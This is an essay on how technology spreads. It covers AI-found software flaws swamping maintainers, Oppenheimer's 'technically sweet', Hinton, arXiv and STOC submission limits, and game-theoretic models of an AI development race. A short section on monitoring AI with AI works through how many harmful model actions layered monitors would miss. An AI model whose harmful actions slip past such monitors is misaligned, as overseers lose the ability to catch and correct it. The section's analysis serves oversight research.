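AI systems now find software flaws much faster than people can fix them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so if the total has more than doubled, the number they exploit has too.

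In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its models to find flaws in important software. By November 2, the project had produced 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers but that were not marked as fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that the project had gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes since early September.

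The real number of fixes is probably higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them, or about one in eight. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small flaw-finding service, so neither is neutral, but both counts show a large backlog.

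Most of these flaws were probably already in the software, so they should not all be counted as problems that AI created. The new tools do add work for maintainers, and a greater risk if attackers find the same flaws first. The simple model also leaves out time. Even if every fix were perfect and r were 0, the backlog would grow as long as reports arrived faster than people could deal with them.

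Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In his newsletter of October 24, 2026, he wrote that the project was receiving about ten new vulnerability reports a day. He could not ignore them, because some were real and the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting, but many others were worthless. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that curl had published by early November, the team had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. Real flaws also take more than one repair each. According to his newsletter of October 16, curl announced 24 vulnerabilities with one release, and Stenberg then needed 55 patches to fix known flaws in three older versions.

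Stenberg responded mainly with rules. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from October 26 people would have to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them. The project also cut the number of proposed code changes that a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI. According to curl's disclosure policy, the project pays nothing for reports, so nobody can earn a reward from it by sending many of them. Like technical solutions, these rules have harmful side effects. For example, attackers can now read about a minor flaw before the team has fixed it. A fair comparison therefore has to estimate r for the rule as well as for the device.

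Anthropic's response was more technical. It had more candidate flaws than its staff could check, so in October it launched a scanner that maintainers can run themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them. This moved much of the checking to the maintainers. Cornelißen's service checks every finding before reporting it and says that developers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. It has far fewer findings than Glasswing, but its results suggest that senders can reduce the burden on maintainers by working more slowly.

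How much work a tool leaves undone can also depend on money. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any full year before, and that the company credits language models for the volume. A company with thousands of paid engineers can handle a number of reports that might overwhelm a few maintainers.

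### Monitoring AI with AI

Developers also use AI to watch for harmful behavior by other AI. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company already runs. His team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

Suppose a model takes a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would miss ten harmful actions and raise about 1,090 alarms, only 90 of them justified. If checking the alarms takes too long, the company might use another model to sort them. If that model also misses 10% of the harmful actions it sees, people will hear about only 81 of the 100.

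This fits Ellul's loop well, since each tool creates work for another tool. But r could still be low. Missing 19 harmful actions is much better than missing 100, provided the monitors don't make everyone less careful. Besides monitoring, a company can forbid a model to take certain actions or decide not to release it.

### Limits on scientific papers

Scientific publishing has responded to a surge in AI-assisted work mainly with rules. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and called the limit a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions for October.

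The limit didn't stop the growth, but one month's figures can't show that it had no effect. October has one more day than September, which would account for about three-quarters of the 4.4% increase, and the total might have been higher without the limit. A limit on each submitter also doesn't limit the number of submitters.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted stricter conditions for its 2027 meeting. According to the committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as either of the two previous meetings received.

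These cases count against Ellul's claim that people see only technical answers, since both organizations quickly thought of rules that needed no new technology. They are weaker evidence that such rules work. Five papers is probably more than most authors would have submitted anyway, and the video tests whether people understand their work but doesn't limit how many submit. Either organization could set a lower limit, but it would turn away more good papers along with the bad ones.

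## Technical sweetness and the pull of what is feasible

People also develop techniques that no earlier problem called for, because someone has seen how to make them work. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the first atomic bombs, described this in April 1954 at a hearing on his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission had suspended the clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript of the hearing, records him saying that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. If he was right, moral and political objections to a workable technique usually come too late to stop it.

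### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, and in principle its power has no upper limit. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to develop a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. The eight members who met that October all advised against it, though they thought the project was more likely than not to succeed. In the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949), six of them wrote that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light."

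President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, when nobody had a working design. Early in 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller found one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer testified that because the 1949 program had been "a tortured thing", people could still argue that they did not want the bomb even if they could have it. He said the new design was so good that nobody could argue about building it, which left only the military, political and humane questions of what to do with the bomb.

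Oppenheimer's explanation is puzzling, because he also insisted that the committee had not based its advice on doubts about feasibility. Its members disliked the weapon itself, and a better design would not make it less terrible. The elegance of the idea may have overcome his scruples, but he also mentioned what the enemy was likely to do and whether the step was inevitable anyway. If an elegant design existed, Soviet physicists could find it too, and American restraint would achieve less. He could have changed his mind for that reason without being attracted to the physics. He also had a motive to stress his later support for the bomb, because the board was judging his loyalty. And he doubted that all his former colleagues would agree that the 1951 design would have changed their advice.

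Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb about a year before the design existed, so the design's sweetness can't have caused his decision. A witness quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* said the overpowering reason for building the bomb was fear that the Soviet Union would build one first. Oppenheimer's committee also stopped raising moral objections in its reports after 1949, before the 1951 design. The simplest explanation is that its members accepted the President's decision. The new design let the project succeed. Oppenheimer thought that without the good ideas of 1951, the United States would still have had no hydrogen bomb in 1954.

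### Can, will and ought

People use Oppenheimer's phrase to support four different claims: that feasible problems attract researchers, that people build whatever they find they can build, that they use whatever they have built, and that they ought to do whatever they can. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others. For example, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. Several countries have since built thousands of hydrogen bombs, but nobody has used one in war, although governments rely on them as a threat.

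Ellul tended to merge the claims. He quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary. Ellul treated the remark as a key to all technical development. He also cited Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, for the view that people will do whatever is technically possible. Soustelle's "necessary" can mean either that France was bound to build a bomb or that it had a duty to build one. Ellul used the word in the first sense and deplored this inevitability.

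The systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan stated the norm in the title of a 1967 paper, *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. He was criticizing planners who let feasibility, which concerns means, set their goals. In 1968 the economist Victor Fuchs used the term "technological imperative" more narrowly, for doctors' desire to do everything they had been trained to do, regardless of the ratio of benefits to costs. His version is the easiest to test because he specified who feels the pull and what they would otherwise have weighed.

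### Los Alamos after the German threat faded

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, lost its original purpose before it succeeded. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, they had good evidence that Germany had given up the attempt. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he was the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. Oppenheimer said Los Alamos had a thousand or more scientists.

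In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from an essay he wrote forty years after the war, Rotblat listed the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Oppenheimer described the same order of events. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. He was recalling conversations from before he announced his departure and from long afterwards, because security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons at the time.

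The pace of the work helps to separate these motives. Oppenheimer testified that the laboratory never worked harder than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the bombing of Japan. The physicists had reason to hurry if they wanted the bomb ready before the war ended, but not if they only wanted to know whether it would work. Oppenheimer also proposed design changes that would have used the scarce nuclear material more efficiently. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, rejected the more elegant design because the changes might cause delay.

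The original argument for the bomb did not apply to Japan. As CERN Courier points out, people at the laboratory knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet few of them questioned whether to continue. Robert Wilson, a physicist who stayed, said in the 1980 documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany surrendered. He compared himself and his colleagues to automatons programmed to do one thing. His account strongly supports Ellul's view, but managers were partly responsible for this momentum. The historian Priscilla McMillan told Voices of the Manhattan Project that Oppenheimer ran the laboratory in a way that kept everyone there. And because Rotblat had to keep quiet, his colleagues could not learn that he had left on principle.

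Curiosity better explains how little the scientists argued. Oppenheimer recalled that people debated the use of the bomb mostly in Chicago and very little at Los Alamos. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part of the project by 1945, and in July about seventy of its scientists signed a petition asking the President not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender. This fits the claim that people ask questions after their technical success, but the Chicago scientists also had more time to talk.

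### How scientists choose problems

Most scientists never face a choice as dramatic as Rotblat's, but feasibility matters a great deal when they decide what to study next. The sociologist Joan Fujimura observed cancer researchers in the 1980s and concluded that to make a problem "do-able", a scientist has to fit together the experiment, the laboratory and the wider world of funders and colleagues. A technically solvable problem may still not be do-able because the laboratory lacks a trained technician or no agency will pay for the work.

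Large datasets show a similar pull. In 2018 Thomas Stoeger and colleagues examined why biologists publish many papers on some human genes and hardly any on others, including genes that may matter for disease. They could predict much of the difference from basic properties of the genes and their proteins, such as length and abundance. These properties had made some genes easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. Scientists kept returning to those genes after better methods had made many others accessible, so an old limit on what was feasible still shaped research.

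This kind of feasibility differs a lot from sweetness. In 2015 Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans analyzed the links between chemicals in millions of biomedical abstracts. Papers that connected chemicals in new ways were more likely to become highly cited, but most papers stayed with familiar connections. They concluded that the extra recognition did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. If scientists followed the most exciting idea they could carry out, they would take more of these risks.

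The economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of expected funding to move a scientist even to a slightly different subject. So a government that wants to steer research away from what is feasible has to pay for it; otherwise, scientists stay close to what they already know how to do.

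### New treatments in medicine

Doctors have sometimes adopted a new procedure almost as soon as it became possible. In the late 1980s surgeons began to remove gallbladders through a few small cuts, using a camera. By 1992 most American gallbladder operations used this method, although surgeons had run very few randomized trials of it. Antonio Legorreta and colleagues found that in one health plan the rate of gallbladder removal by any method rose from 1.35 per 1,000 members in 1988 to 2.15 in 1992, an increase of 59%. Gallstones had not become that much more common in four years, so surgeons were operating on people whom they would earlier have left alone.

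Fuchs's imperative explains part of this increase. But patients recovered from the new operation in days instead of weeks, so someone with mild symptoms could reasonably accept it after refusing the old one. We can't tell from the figures how many of the additional operations were worthwhile.

The use of one breast cancer treatment is stronger evidence that doctors will do things because they can. In the 1990s American doctors gave more than 30,000 women very high doses of chemotherapy and then restored their bone marrow with transplanted cells. Nobody had shown that this worked better than ordinary chemotherapy. Researchers struggled to recruit women for trials because women could get the treatment without joining one. Doctors largely gave it up after results from most of the trials, reported in 1999, showed that it did not help women live longer. Its spread also depended on people outside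 medicine. Insurers refused to pay for what they considered an experiment until patients sued them and some states required them to cover it.

The anthropologist Barbara Koenig observed how "can" turned into "ought" as hospital staff introduced plasma exchange, in which a machine removes and replaces the liquid part of a patient's blood. At first doctors treated it as an experiment. As nurses took over the machine and the work became routine, the staff came to feel obliged to offer it, though the evidence for its benefits was still weak. Their sense of duty grew out of repetition rather than a prior rule that they must do whatever they could. A hospital may therefore prevent it from forming by requiring a trial before a treatment becomes routine.

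### Hinton and the prospect of discovery

Some AI researchers have described their own motives in Oppenheimer's terms. Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on the neural networks behind current AI. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about technical sweetness. After he left Google in 2023, an article in the San Juan Daily Star reported that he no longer did so.

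In 2015 the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian heard Hinton tell the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". But he later said that he was not very aware of the risks when he was helping to develop AI (Sun, 2025, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*). This may be true of the 1980s, but by 2015 he knew of at least one serious risk, and he continued the work for another eight years. The earlier remark is better evidence of his motives at the time because he made it while still doing the work and it did not flatter him.

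Hinton has since become much more worried. Fortune (2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Yet CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he would do the same research again in the same circumstances.

Hinton's career also shows how little technical sweetness can achieve alone. He worked on neural networks from the 1970s, when few other researchers thought they had much future, so his interest in the problem clearly mattered. But neural networks spread through industry only after about 2012, when companies began to spend heavily on the chips and data the networks needed. Hinton himself now explains what companies do by their focus on short-term profits, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*.

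### Famous problems as benchmarks

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected on September 11, 2026, to how AI companies choose problems. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major open problems but argues that companies harm mathematics by using them as benchmarks, because solving them is only a means to understanding. The declaration appeared three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, 2026).

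A famous problem is do-able in Fujimura's sense once a model is good enough. The public has heard of it, and it has a precise statement and a clear test of success, while understanding has no such test. The medalists complained that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. The companies follow the sequence Oppenheimer described, in which they get the result first and consider its value later.

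In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, who also holds the medal, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but rejected the ranking of understanding above solutions. He wrote that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means, and he counts himself among those whom the declaration might seem to call wrong. But his own story supports the medallists on another point, that failed attempts can be valuable in ways that don't matter to a company that only wants the answer. At about eleven, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later.

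Gowers also described how a new capability can remove a reason for other work. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without insights from that research, so one of the group's main motives has gone. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, so his case is a small test of whether researchers continue with a method after a more effective one appears.

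The mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that the medalists' objections would seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argued that standards of understanding have always changed, and that communities of mathematicians can interpret AI's proofs as they have interpreted very long human ones. This is plausible, but it requires people who want to interpret the proofs, and the medalists worry that there will be too few of them.

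The declaration ends by claiming that the people who control AI will largely decide whether it benefits or damages the field. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, objected that the declaration gives no argument for this. He is right, but part of the claim is easy to defend. Identifiable people at AI companies choose which problems to attempt and when to announce the results, and they could wait for a proper write-up. It is much less certain that they can also determine what becomes of mathematics as a profession.

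### Feasible things that nobody builds

Feasibility seems to influence what gets built more than it does, because ideas that nobody builds leave few records. Almost all of Ellul's examples are things that were built. Suppose engineers know how to make 1,000 things and make 50 of them. A historian who studies only those 50 will find that all of them were feasible, even though only 5% of the feasible things were made.

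In 2007 Paola Giuri and colleagues reported, from a survey of European patents, that owners had left about 36% of them unused, in many cases to block competitors. Most of the patents were in use, which is some support for Ellul. But people rarely pay to patent an idea unless they expect it to be valuable, so the share in use would probably be far lower among everything that engineers could make.

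Governments have also left some striking possibilities alone. In 1954 Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first hydrogen bomb. Nobody built it, even during the Cold War. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but there is no proof that anyone has cloned a human. Many countries ban human cloning, and few people want it enough to take the medical and legal risks.

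Even a rich sponsor and a feared rival may not be enough to carry a technical project to completion. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered bomber, at a time when some officials believed the Soviet Union was ahead. In ground tests, engineers ran aircraft engines on reactor heat, but shielding the crew made an airplane very heavy, and long-range missiles could do much of the bomber's job. President Kennedy canceled the program.

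People need less support to act on what is feasible when the technique is cheap. The atomic bomb cost the United States about $2 billion, so it required a government's consent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. His team was small, and most experts thought the experiment premature. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019. Once a few people can carry out an idea with ordinary laboratory equipment, their curiosity or ambition may be enough to make it happen, and those who object can often respond only afterwards.

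## Competition as the force behind adoption

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, and fear that the Soviet Union would build one first seems to have been the main reason. Rivalry of this kind could explain much of what Ellul called automatism without assuming that technology has an inner force. In competitive selection, methods spread because the people who use them displace, outgrow or frighten those who do not. A method can spread this way even if everyone involved dislikes it.

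### Elimination, imitation and fear

Sometimes a method spreads although nobody switches to it. Suppose that firms using method A grow by 5% a year, firms using method B grow by 3%, and A starts with 1% of the industry's output. After t years, the ratio of A's output to B's is

(1/99) × (1.05/1.03)ᵗ

Method A reaches half of the industry's output after about 239 years, or after about 30 years if its users grow by 20% a year instead. No manager has to compare the two methods for this to happen, and method B's users may still believe that theirs is better while their share of the market shrinks.

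Competition can spread a method even if it leaves its users worse off. Farming probably spread through much of Europe in roughly this way. Archaeologists have found that early farmers in many places were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farming fed more people on the same land, and farmers who migrated from Anatolia gradually replaced or absorbed most of the foragers.

A method usually spreads much faster when surviving losers copy the winner than when competition eliminates them. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1870 and 1871, other European armies adopted Prussian ideas about conscription, reserves and general staffs. The US Army also adopted a version of the Prussian spiked helmet for its dress uniform. Imitators have to work out why the winner won, and they can get it wrong.

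People may also adopt a method early because they are afraid of losing, even when the danger is not real. The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German bomb program that never came close to success. Around 1960, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Unlike elimination, which favors methods that give their users an advantage, fear can spread useless or wasteful ones.

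### Ellul's two accounts of rivalry

Ellul argued from competition in 1954, when he wrote that only a technical force can oppose a technical force. His argument does not depend on people admiring efficiency.

In 1977 he again argued that rivalry drives technical growth that nobody wants. But he also called the arms race a rationalization for a passion for technology. On that view, governments want the weapons anyway and use the enemy as an excuse.

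These explanations lead to different predictions. If governments build weapons because they fear a rival, they should build fewer when the rival disappears, but if the rival is only an excuse, they should find another and keep building. The end of the Cold War supports the first prediction. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in the 2020s, and American military spending fell by roughly a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. Spending still remained very high, which could be due to a passion for technology, jobs in weapons factories or the country's remaining enemies. The hurry at Los Alamos after Germany's surrender is better evidence for passion, though the war with Japan continued.

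### Selection among societies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism, a mechanism that could make technological determinism plausible. Societies try different combinations of technology and institutions, and those whose combinations produce more wealth or military power conquer their rivals, outgrow them or frighten them into changing. Competition thus keeps societies on a fairly narrow path, even if nobody chose it.

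The mechanism works only if societies have rivals, differences in power affect who survives or whom others copy, and a successful combination lasts long enough to spread. Where these conditions hold, competition also supplies the measure missing from Ellul's claim. Engineers can't rank two methods until somebody decides what to count, but one army can defeat another without any agreement on a measure. The measure that competition supplies is wealth and military strength, which may be a poor guide to how well people live.

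Dafoe argued that determinists and scholars who emphasize social choice can both be right, because they often study change at different scales. A village can refuse a technique for decades, and a lucky ruler can survive a bad decision. Over centuries and across many societies, luck tends to even out and small differences in growth add up, as they did for methods A and B.

In Japan, for example, the Tokugawa rulers restricted gunmaking in the seventeenth century, after they had ended the country's civil wars. They also limited foreign contact, and for more than two hundred years they suffered little for having outdated weapons. Then American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports, and within a few decades Japan had built a modern army and navy. The Japanese were free to neglect the gun only while stronger rivals stayed away, a condition that a historian who studied only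 the 1700s could reasonably miss.

Even at the largest scale, competition may leave many details open. It can push every great power to build railroads without determining how far apart the rails are. Dafoe treated his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory in which other pressures, such as the preferences of social groups, also select technologies.

*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) connects competitive pressure and technology to the internal structure of states. Anarchy here means that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. Japan is again an example. To pay for and recruit a modern army, its new government replaced the feudal domains with prefectures in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and abolished the samurai's stipends in 1876. Since Ellul counted organization as technique, selection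 among institutions matters as much to his argument as selection among weapons. But rivals can survive with different institutions. Because the sea and a strong navy protected it, Britain relied on volunteers until 1916, while the other European great powers conscripted their soldiers.

### Two centuries of adoption

If competition between states drives adoption, new technologies should spread faster when states have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using data on twenty technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They reasoned that established industries lobby against new technologies, and that a government worried about attack or coercion has more reason to resist that lobbying. They expected governments to worry more when power was spread among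 many states.

Their measure of concentration is 0 if every state has the same share of the world's population, industry and military resources, and 1 if a single state has everything. When concentration was 0.24 instead of its average of 0.28, use of these technologies per person grew about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, or 31% faster. In a case study of Sweden's first railroads, they found that concern about international competition had led politicians to support construction.

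This is substantial evidence for Dafoe's mechanism, but weaker than the number of observations suggests. Milner and Solstad used more than 80,000, but every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so there are only 188 separate values of concentration. Anything else that changed worldwide in the same years could have affected the result. Milner and Solstad also found that past changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption. This makes it less likely that adoption caused the changes in concentration, but a third factor could still have caused both.

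### A race that neither side wants

Two rivals can end up with a result they both dislike even if they understand their situation perfectly. Suppose two companies are developing the same dangerous technology, and each can be cautious or speed up. The table gives one company's payoffs in three versions of the race, and the other company faces the same payoffs.

| Company | Rival | Original race | Smaller gain from racing alone | Penalty of 2 for speeding up |
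|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Speeds up | Cautious | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Cautious | Speeds up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speeds up | Speeds up | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the original race, each company gets a payoff of 3 if both are cautious and 2 if both speed up. But each does better by speeding up, whatever its rival does. Its payoff rises from 3 to 4 if the rival is cautious, and from 1 to 2 if the rival speeds up. Both therefore speed up and get 2 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

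Caution can become stable if racing ahead alone pays less, perhaps because the companies have agreed to share profits. With a payoff of 2.5 for the lone racer, a company that expects its rival to be cautious prefers to be cautious too. However, a company that expects its rival to speed up will still speed up. If q is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution is the better choice when

3q + 1(1 − q) > 2.5q + 2(1 − q)

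which means that q must be above two-thirds. Two companies that both want to be careful may still race if neither trusts the other enough.

With a penalty of 2 for speeding up, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust no longer matters. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, but somebody has to detect the speeding up and collect the penalty.

Repeating the race can sometimes replace a penalty. Suppose the original race has many rounds, and that after each one there is a probability δ of another. Both companies are cautious until one speeds up, and then the other speeds up in every later round. A company that stays cautious can expect 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that speeds up first gets 4 once and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Caution is therefore stable if δ is at least one-half. If a company can speed up for two rounds before its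 rival reacts, δ has to be at least 0.71. The threat of retaliation doesn't work if the winner can put the loser out of business.

This race supports Ellul's weaker claim that separate decisions can add up to growth that nobody wants, but not the stronger claim that nobody decides, since both companies make real choices.

### Knowing a rival's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more for winning than reducing safety does.

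Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an additional risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

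s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Teams that know only their own capability take more risks when they are weak. A team with capability x chooses safety level s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. When all teams know each other's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If that lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. The table applies the model's formulas to four cases.

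| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Disaster risk if no one knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. The second and third rows show that e and μ determine whether the risk is greater when teams know only their own capability or when they know everyone's. Adding teams usually increases the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested merging teams and building trust between them, and they noted that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust.

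The result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it does not count against inspecting safety precautions. In the two-company race with a smaller gain from racing alone, an inspector could make caution possible by assuring each company that the other was being careful. The model also has a single winner and no later rounds, so it omits the threat of retaliation that can keep rivals cautious.

### An experiment with paired players

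In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

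In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

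In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Pairs in the two riskier groups would score much higher if both players always chose Safe, although choosing Unsafe earned more points in any single round.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict what they did. Both hypotheses failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%.

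The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. In a simple comparison, they chose it significantly more often than either of the other groups. But the groups played at different times, and about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

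Fernández Domingos and Han then explored 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not predicted. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficients in the two most detailed regressions were 0.64 and 0.61. A coefficient of 0.61 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to players in an average race position who had chosen Safe in the previous round.

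The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Race position was significant in only one of the four regressions that included it. In that one, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had just chosen Safe. But if a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign.

Even the response to rivals is uncertain. If two people who like taking risks happen to be paired, each one's choices will predict the other's even though neither is reacting to the other. The regression the researchers planned in advance allows for such differences between pairs. Its coefficient for the rival's previous choice was only 0.28 and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

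Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased Unsafe play. That would require a comparison with people who faced the same choices alone. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an accident with a dangerous technology may harm many other people.

### Where competition loses its force

A monopoly can keep a useful technique out of use for years. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built an answering machine that recorded calls on magnetic tape. Bell Labs' parent company, AT&T, controlled most American telephone service, and its managers stopped the work because they feared that customers would use the telephone less if someone might record them. AT&T had no serious rival that could win customers by offering the machine. But a monopoly is not necessarily more cautious, since its customers also have nowhere to go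 if it adopts a harmful technique.

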